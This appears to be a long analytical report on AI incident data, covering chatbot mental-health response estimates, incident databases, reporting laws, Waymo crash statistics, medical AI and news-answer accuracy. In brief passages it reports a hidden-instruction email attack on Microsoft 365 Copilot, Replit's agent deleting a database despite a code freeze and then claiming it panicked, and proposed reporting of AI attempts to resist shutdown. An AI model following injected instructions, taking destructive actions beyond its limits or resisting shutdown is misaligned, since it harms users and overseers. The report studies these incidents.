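The OECD's monitor had the opposite problem. Its 77 matches for 2025 shrank to three individual cases once the researchers had removed duplicates and general stories. The apparent trend therefore depends almost entirely on what they count:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Assessed harms in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
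| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Under the researchers' rules, a search with fewer than three matches in either year can't support a trend, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024. They treat its figures as a lower bound on harm, but that bound is so far below 2.4 million that it barely affects the result.

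The estimates in the last row are calculated differently, starting from ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 140 million in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States. ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main AI services fell from about 75% to 60%, so scaling up to include the other services gives about 34 million American chatbot users a week at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.

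OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

For the share of bad responses, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's tests of successive models. They assumed 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This produces the 2.4 million and 4 million bad responses. The harm rates are then:

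- 2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 60%
- 2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million = 33%

The second rate is about 0.55 times the first. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but the result is right.) The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, but the chance of getting one nearly halved, so the class is "mitigating".

The yearly averages hide a sharp drop in the second half of 2025. On the same assumptions, bad responses reached roughly 600,000 in July 2025 and fell to roughly 130,000 in December, about the same as in January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within a single period.

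### How far to trust the result

To allow for error, the researchers assumed that the true harm figures were probably between half and twice their estimates, and that the exposure figures could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way. They drew many random values from those ranges and classified each draw. They reported 58.6% of the draws as mitigating, 31.6% as unclassifiable and 9.8% as escalating.

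Most of the 31.6% comes from a correction, so it isn't the chance that the harm rate barely changed. The harm rate fell in about 82% of draws, rose in about 14%, and was nearly flat in the rest. Because the draws disagree about the direction, the researchers then reduce the classifiable share to the difference between the first two figures, about 68%. This correction is cautious, but it means the 58.6% isn't simply the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

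The draws also treat harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. Overestimating the number of conversations by the same factor in both years would inflate the number of bad responses by that factor too, leaving the harm rate unchanged. The result therefore depends entirely on the 60%, 20% and 8% figures.

Those figures are unreliable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that OpenAI made its mental health tests deliberately hard and that their error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", so it is unlikely that 60% of all such conversations in 2024 went badly. OpenAI also built the tests around cases its existing models were handling poorly, which can exaggerate improvement. Similarly, a class retested only on the questions it got wrong will probably score higher even if nobody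 has learned anything.

Other figures from OpenAI suggest a real but smaller improvement. According to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*, clinicians who reviewed difficult test cases found 52% fewer problematic answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. A 52% reduction would bring 60% down to 29%, not 8%. If ChatGPT had answered at that level from August onwards, the harm rate for 2025 would have been about 43% instead of 33%. KTNV also reports that OpenAI internally estimated the update cut bad responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide by about 65%. That estimate is better evidence than the tests if it reflects ordinary use, but outsiders can't check it.

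The biggest assumption is that OpenAI's figures represent every chatbot. By May 2026, Google had published no comparable data for Gemini, the second-placed chatbot. Companion apps such as Character.AI have fewer users, but they are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the widely reported suicides. The apps' characters also tend to agree with users instead of challenging them.

If ChatGPT handled 65% of the conversations in 2025 and no other chatbot improved, the overall rate would still fall from 60% to about 43%. If ChatGPT also improved only as much as the clinicians found, the rate would fall to about 49%. The rate would therefore still fall with both changes, but we can't be very confident in that result. With a fall that small, the researchers' own formula would assign about 70% of the weight to "unclassifiable".

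An average can also improve while some people's risk gets worse. A better ChatGPT doesn't protect a teenager who only talks to a companion app, and the estimate would barely change if that app became more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for companion apps, which would be more useful to a regulator than a single figure for all chatbots.

Finally, the estimate covers bad responses, so it doesn't show how many people were harmed, or how they would have fared if they had talked to nobody.

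### What the yearly totals support

The AI Index curve shows that publicly reported harm and near harm involving AI has grown, since editors found and accepted far more incidents for 2025 than for 2023. Total harm has probably grown too, because use has risen so much that only a steep fall in the harm rate would have offset it. The curve does not show that the harm rate rose. It also includes both accidents and misuse, so even a rising harm rate wouldn't show that systems were getting worse at their jobs.

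*The Watchtower Imperative* argues that incident totals are severe underestimates. That is almost certainly true, but it concerns the number of incidents, not how fast that number is growing. If the count misses the same share of harms every year, the growth rate is accurate. If people are getting better at noticing and reporting AI's part in harm, the count exaggerates the growth.

Stanford HAI points out that the OECD's monitor also shows a sharp rise, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because both collections rely mainly on news reports and probably share many sources. More media interest in AI would raise both counts.

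A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked organisations directly about AI incidents instead of relying on press reports. The share reporting any incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Affected organisations therefore seem to have had more incidents each. But the figures don't include how much each organisation used AI, so they can't show whether the systems got worse or were used more.

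## Who uses incident records, and what reporting the law requires

Incident records can be useful even if their totals are unreliable. A hospital planning a chatbot for patients would benefit from knowing how similar chatbots went wrong, whether or not it knows how many failed last year.

*Funding the AIID*, an appeal for sponsors by the founder of the AI Incident Database, lists central banks, intergovernmental bodies, researchers, educators, consultants and start-ups that sell compliance software among the database's users (McGregor, 2026). The site had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and that November it sent out enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor acknowledges that some of those users may have been AI agents, and the download figure doesn't show whether anyone acted on the records.

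McGregor (2026) gives more specific examples in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. The Guardian relied on the database's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". The OECD drew on the database's work for its common framework for reporting incidents, and the standards bodies ETSI and ISO then began work on their own incident standards. Researchers also use the collections as data, as Raji and colleagues did when they sorted failures by cause.

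People also cite incident records in policy debates, sometimes for claims the records can't support. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) linked calls for a national database to a rise of almost 50% in the OECD's incident count over six months. The case for better records doesn't depend on that rise, which can't show that AI had become more dangerous.

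Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI risk in government, industry, universities and civil society. The interviewees consistently wanted to know which harms are growing and which apply to their own organisation. Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risk and sponsors the AI Incident Database, has built a tool for finding the harms that apply to a particular organisation.

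### Matching past incidents to planned uses

*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) explains why searching for a product's name, the obvious way to find relevant incidents, works badly. Incidents involving a popular model come from many unrelated uses, so most of the results are irrelevant. The search also misses incidents in which a different product failed at the same job.

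Trustible compares what the systems are for:

1. For each past incident, a language model writes a short statement of the system's intended use, as someone might have written it before launch.
2. For each planned deployment, the software reduces the company's own description to the same kind of statement. It leaves out details such as data handling and review status.
3. The software turns each statement into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
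4. It compares the lists and picks out the incidents whose intended uses are closest to the planned one.

The incidents need rewriting because reports of failures rarely describe what the system was supposed to do. Suppose a housing association wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about rent rules. A search for its chosen product would not find the Air Canada case. Trustible's method might find it if the case were described as "answers customers' questions about company policy", which is close to the association's plan.

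If the search finds nothing, the plan may still be dangerous. The database mostly contains events that attracted media or academic attention, and a new use of AI has no past incidents to find. The language model may also misdescribe an incident, or the company may leave something important out of its inventory. Many matches don't prove that a plan is dangerous either, because a use of AI can collect many incidents just by being common.

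Kornilova of Trustible and her co-authors give no figures for how often the matches are relevant. The method is still a sensible way to list what to test before launch.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

People who want better AI incident records often point to aviation, which has confidential reporting, investigators with access to records, and mandatory fixes.

Pilots and other aviation workers can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because NASA, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), doesn't regulate airlines. Wei and Heim write that the system removes identifying details from reports and that the FAA, with some exceptions, can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

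Near misses are valuable partly because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but journalists have little reason to write about most of them.

The NTSB investigates serious aircraft accidents. It can examine flight recorders and maintenance records, and it lets outside experts and the companies involved take part. It can't order changes, but the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft.

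Self-driving cars already have some of the safety oversight that aviation has. The NTSB investigated the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin, and US regulators can order recalls. Chatbots and AI agents have no confidential reporting system on the scale of aviation's, no permanent investigator with a general right to see the records, and no equivalent of the airworthiness directive.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identify three kinds of information that public incident databases leave out:

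- *Activity logs* record the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the material the agent read, its written reasoning and the actions it took.
- *System details* include the exact version of the model, the settings it ran with and any recent changes.
- *Tool information* covers which programs and accounts the agent could use, what it did with them and what errors came back.

Without this information, investigators often can't tell why an agent failed. In the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, researchers hid instructions in an email. Ezell and colleagues write that the assistant may not have distinguished those instructions from the user's request, or may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures would need different fixes, and it isn't clear from the public advisories which one occurred.

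When Replit's agent deleted a database, the public saw Jason Lemkin's screenshots and the agent's claim that it panicked. A full log could show what the agent had read just before it ran the command, and whether the code freeze instruction was still in the text it was working from. Even that might not fully explain the deletion, because an agent's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its decision.

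AI companies may also delete their logs. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers arrange to have none kept by default. Someone who discovers an agent's serious mistake two months later might find that the logs are gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions.

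Outsiders sometimes get access. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it examined the agents' reasoning, which it could hardly have seen without OpenAI's cooperation. But a company with more to hide could refuse to cooperate.

Aviation's confidential reporting system might not work for AI. American railways tried a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim think AI companies might be reluctant to join because they compete fiercely and guard technical details. Some of the FAA's other reporting programmes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

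### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

McGregor thinks the main obstacle is legal liability. A good incident report explains what went wrong, who suffered and why. An injured customer's lawyer would want that report and could demand it during discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant evidence. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore have a strong reason not to write them down.

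He points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Courts increasingly treat software as a product that can be defective, which makes records of harm riskier to keep.

Evidence from other industries supports him. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery. They also warn that firms may deliberately document less if they expect the records to end up in court.

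The Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national AI incident database, disagrees about the effect on lawsuits. Its director of US AI governance told Bloomberg Government that reporting reduces a company's legal risk, because a firm that learned from incidents and made improvements can show that it acted reasonably. Both sides can be right, because a record helps a company that fixed the problem but hurts one that knew about it and did nothing. A company must decide whether to record an incident before it knows how well the repair will go.

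McGregor advises companies to collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn these into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make each company's products safer, but it wouldn't help competitors avoid the same mistakes, and victims could find it harder to prove their cases.

He also wants AI to have a "blameless" safety culture like aviation's, in which people treat a first failure as a chance to learn. But aviation's confidential reports don't stop crash victims from suing airlines. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and accountability, because the threat of punishment discourages voluntary reports. That seems better than asking victims to give up their claims so that engineers can learn.

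### Whether to start with security

In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a set of slides for a government workshop, McGregor (2026) recommends that governments start by collecting AI security incidents, in which someone attacks or compromises an AI system. Governments already help run catalogues of software vulnerabilities, and companies generally accept that sharing this information benefits them. McGregor calls AI security "commercially simpler" than accidents, which raise questions of product liability. He hopes governments will build the capacity to cover other incidents later.

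The main problem with this order is that it postpones the records most relevant to the worry about AI being given jobs it can't do. Nobody hacked New York's business chatbot or Commonwealth Bank's voice bot, and nearly half the cases of actual harm in the Agent Incident Registry had no attacker either. A security database would miss most failures of this kind, and political interest might fade before anyone expanded it.

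Security practices can also be wrong for accidents. Security teams often keep a vulnerability quiet until a patch is ready, because publishing it can help criminals. Wei and Heim argue that people need to share safety hazards to learn from them, and that those hazards are often harder for developers to fix than vulnerabilities. McGregor recognises this difference and wants governments to label security data clearly so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI incidents.

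A better starting point, also in his slides, may be the AI that governments use themselves. They use a lot of it, so they have their own reasons to record its accidents. A city could publish its chatbot's errors without forcing any company to report. Like companies, officials don't want to publicize their mistakes, but voters and auditors can pressure them to do it.

### What the law requires

None of the main European or American reporting laws requires a company to report a chatbot's wrong answer unless serious harm follows.

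| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Public reports? | Does it cover a wrong chatbot answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | Not required | Only if serious harm follows |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, mainly to national authorities | Serious incidents | Not required | Only if the system is high-risk and serious harm follows |
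| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Not required | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A few frontier developers, to the state | Much the same as SB 53 | Not required | No |
| H.R. 9333, a US bill | Volunteers, to a national database | Flaws, even without harm | Undecided | Possibly |

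The EU's definition of a serious incident covers four kinds of harm, as *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna explains. They are death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The AI system can cause the harm indirectly, for instance when a person acts on its output. A wrong answer, a misclassified document or a temporary outage doesn't count as a serious incident by itself, according to Infor.pl's *AI popełniła poważny błąd*.

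Jake Moffatt's lost refund would therefore not qualify, because an airline's customer service chatbot isn't a high-risk system and the loss was small. A wrongful arrest like Robert Dillon's might qualify if it happened in the EU once the high-risk rules apply, because those rules cover biometric systems and such an arrest can violate fundamental rights.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report a serious incident once it finds that its system caused the incident or probably did. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for some of the gravest cases. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

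The EU has delayed much of this. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and biometrics, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 didn't change, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

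Article 73 may formally apply already, because it isn't in the chapter on high-risk systems. But it only concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems those are don't apply yet, so providers probably have little to report under it before December 2027.

Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025, but its threshold for reporting can also be unclear. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) describes a report OpenAI filed that the Act may not have required.

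The amendments also give the AI Office a larger role. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and will receive some serious incident reports directly. That may bring more of the reports together, but Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to combine or publish them, so researchers might learn very little from them.

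SB 53 and the RAISE Act are narrower still. They apply to the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, so they don't cover a city that runs a chatbot or a bank that cuts jobs too early. Neither law requires the state to publish individual reports. SB 53 creates a way for the public to report incidents. China requires AI services to let users report problems and requires companies to report illegal content to the government, as Wei and Heim describe.

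H.R. 9333 is the broadest of these measures but the weakest. U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), introduced on June 18, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop a voluntary reporting programme. The revised text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) adds details of a national database. The revised text defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. A chatbot's tendency to misstate the minimum wage could fit that definition, but nobody would have to report it. The bill leaves NIST to work out with others when to make flaws public.

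A competing House bill would require reporting, but only for dangerous events. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have to tell the Department of Commerce within seven days about events such as stolen models or attempts to resist shutdown. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* adds that developers could face penalties of up to $2 million per violation and that the bill would shield their reports from public disclosure.

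As of September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A separate federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to report safety incidents. It belongs to a package that would also override state frontier safety laws, including California's and New York's.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping reporting requirements could burden companies and produce little useful information. This is a fair objection to requiring reports of every wrong answer, since a popular chatbot may give thousands a day. The Future Society proposes compulsory reports for the gravest events and voluntary ones for near misses and operational failures. Another option would be to have companies report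 error rates for important tasks, which would be more useful to regulators than reports of individual mistakes.

### Whether the records have prevented repeats

Nobody seems to have shown that a record of an AI incident stopped another organisation from repeating it. McGregor started the database because companies kept making the same mistakes. In June 2026 he wrote that the network of shared records he had hoped for had not formed. Wei and Heim found that people working on AI still had no agreed methods for investigating incidents or evaluating fixes.

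Some of the best evidence for compulsory reporting comes from cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The requirement may have worked by making companies more careful, rather than by helping them learn from each other's breaches. If so, a public archive that companies have no legal duty to report to might prevent much less harm.

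Knowing about an earlier failure isn't enough to prevent a similar one either. New York's commissioner for small business services knew about the Air Canada case and said the same thing couldn't happen to government, while his city's chatbot was giving illegal advice. Lawyers have also kept filing invented citations after other lawyers' cases made the news. Replit changed its product after its agent deleted Lemkin's data, but the company was reacting to its own very public failure, which it didn't need a database to learn about.

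Prevention would be hard to see, however. If a company reads about Air Canada and cancels its own chatbot, no incident occurs and nobody writes a news story. Trustible could test for prevention by showing its matches to a randomly chosen half of its customers, then checking whether those customers changed their plans more often than the others and had fewer failures of the kinds the matches described.

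## Failure rates measured in real use

Waymo publishes how far its cars travel without a human driver, so robotaxis offer some of the best evidence of how often a deployed AI system fails. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes causing any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95% lower. That works out to about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

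The company builds its human benchmark in three steps:

1. It takes police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways.
2. It adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.
3. It raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

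The third step raises the human rate by nearly half, which makes Waymo look better by comparison. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. The method comes from a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, published in 2025 and covering 56.7 million miles. The 2026 figures are the company's own update.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, they found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

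The three researchers' main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Until June 2025, American rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, including things people don't call the police about, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers therefore read the companies' description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

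The result depends heavily on which crashes are judged serious enough to count. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in the study, or about 7.4 per million miles. If all of them counted, Waymo's crash rate would be 83% higher than that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 64 were, or might be, serious enough. About 203, more than three times as many, would have to count for Waymo's rate to match that of human drivers.

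An error that large seems unlikely. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a written version of the same test to crashes from all the robotaxi companies. It counted 26.8% of them, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 61% below the human rate. But the companies write the descriptions, and both methods depend on them. Jang found that of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, at least 20 had a description that never mentioned it. (Teoh and colleagues avoided this particular problem by using the airbag field in the data.)

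The two comparisons differ most on San Francisco. Waymo puts its injury crash rate there 90% below the human rate, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Part of the gap comes from counting different crashes, since Teoh and colleagues' figures for injury crashes alone give a reduction of about 76%. The human benchmarks also differ widely, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the other. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a little of this difference. Geography probably explains more, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. In Austin they found Waymo's rate 3% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had driven too little there for the difference to mean much.

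Neither comparison provides much evidence about deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of also having none.

The 82% reduction in injury crashes also partly reflects how often Waymo's cars are empty, which has nothing to do with how well they drive. Nobody was inside in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent difference between robotaxis and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Exposing fewer people to crashes is still a benefit, unless empty robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it out.

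### Whether the average driver is the right comparison

Human crash rates include crashes by drivers who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues write that crashing less often than this average doesn't make a driverless car "safe". Streetsblog (2026), a transport news site, described the human standard as much too low in its headline on the study.

The right benchmark depends on the decision. A city wondering whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should compare them with its current drivers, including those who drive drunk. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a comparison with taxi drivers, but Waymo says no public data would allow a proper one.

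The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, applied a stricter benchmark using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than people driving newer cars with modern safety features. The analysis accounts for human drivers having older cars, but not for some of them being drunk.

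I think the evidence is good enough to conclude that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on the streets in these studies. It comes from several methods with different weaknesses, although all of them use Waymo's mileage figures. The evidence doesn't cover other companies or places with heavy snow, where neither Waymo nor its human benchmark has been tested.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

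On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but didn't stop, and the water reportedly swept it into a waterway. Waymo restricted its cars' operation in bad weather the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. A full fix was still in development in mid-May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

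Some of Waymo's cars also drove past ramp-closure signs into closed freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In June the company recalled 3,871 vehicles over this.

In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the country. On November 19, it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and a separate one over police officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, describes one case in which a car followed an officer's directions, something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Both recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles,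 the motoring journalist Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Waymo's 2025 school bus repair is also in doubt. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began reviewing it in November 2026 because most of the recorded incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited.

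The original recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, limits the defect to software released on or after August 20, 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the problem. A crash rate averaged over hundreds of millions of miles combines many versions of the software, so it can look excellent even when the newest version has a new fault.

### How a safer driver can make stranger mistakes

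Waymo's crash record and its recalls are compatible because people and software tend to fail for different reasons. Many human crashes happen because the driver is drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone, which software never is. But a person can usually work out that a road is closed even if she has never seen cones and barriers arranged that way, because she knows what roadworks are for. The software may have no rule or training example that covers the scene.

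Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 1,000 crashes, 950 from inattention and similar lapses and 50 from unusual situations. A machine that avoids nine-tenths of the first kind but has three times as many of the second would have 95 plus 150, or 245 in total. It would crash about 75% less than people despite being three times worse at handling unusual situations. These numbers are invented, but the real crash data show a similar unevenness. Waymo reports that its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Most of these rear-end crashes seem to involve someone else hitting the Waymo, since Teoh and colleagues found that its cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

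The crash rate leaves out many of the strange failures. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed freeway lanes, and its human benchmark excludes freeways anyway. Atherton lists two other incidents that the crash rate leaves out. One Waymo reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, prompting its passenger to get out, and another reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Someone could die because an ambulance was delayed, even if the car hit nothing.

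It is harder to show that people would rarely make these mistakes. Nobody has measured how often human drivers enter closed freeways per mile, and Americans drive into floodwater often enough for the National Weather Service to run a campaign against it. But every car in Waymo's flood recall had the same defect, while one person's bad decision about a flooded road doesn't mean that thousands of other drivers will make it too. Waymo could also restrict every car within a day, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do.

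### Medicine

The best-known failure rate in medical AI comes from a sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff can treat it early.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed about 67% of these patients. It raised an alert for 18% of all patients, and about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

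The 67 patients didn't all go untreated, because doctors were looking for sepsis too. The model flagged only 183 septic patients whom doctors had missed and who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. It generated nearly 7,000 alerts to find them.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the Epic model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The model did it 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 53% of the time using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Its scores apparently relied largely on signs that doctors were already responding to the illness.

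Both studies describe the original model. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 67% figure therefore doesn't apply to the revised version, and each hospital has to measure how well its current version works. Other sepsis software has done better. The developers of a system used at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network reported in 2022 that it identified 82% of cases, though they had an interest in the result and definitions of sepsis vary between studies.

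Breast cancer screening has better evidence, including a direct comparison with people. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI assigned each scan to one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings and may have been missed by the screening, occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI group did no worse, and its radiologists did far less reading. That supports using AI to assist radiologists, but the trial did not test replacing all of them.

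For most medical AI, the available figures are recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical testing. This is decent evidence that some devices reach hospitals without enough testing.

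But 6% is a share of products, not the chance that a device will harm a patient. A program that reads a million scans a year counts the same as one that reads a hundred. Some recalls also concern faults unrelated to the AI. The FDA also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions, but not the number of times each device was used. In one case on Atherton's list, a patient alleges that an AI-assisted navigation system contributed to a stroke during sinus surgery, but there is no public failure rate to compare it with.

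### Answers about the news

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, then rated about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

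That figure covers significant problems of all kinds, though people often quote it as the share of answers that were wrong. Sourcing problems, such as links that did not support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

The journalists chose a fixed set of news questions, so the study does not measure how often ordinary users get bad answers. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they compete with the assistants for audiences and object to how the assistants use news articles. I doubt this accounts for the finding that one answer in five had a major inaccuracy, but it is a reason for outsiders to repeat the ratings.

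In an earlier, smaller BBC test, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had significant problems. That fell to 37% in the BBC's part of the later study. The assistants have since moved to newer models, so even the later figures may be out of date.

Human journalists also make many mistakes. In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier asked people quoted or mentioned in American local newspaper stories to check the stories for errors, and they reported at least one in 61% of them. This doesn't show that newspapers are less accurate than chatbots, because the people in a story can spot a wrong job title that an outside rater would miss, and they may report an error when they simply dislike the emphasis. A fair comparison would need the same raters to judge articles and AI answers about the same events without knowing which was which.

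### Where nobody publishes the denominator

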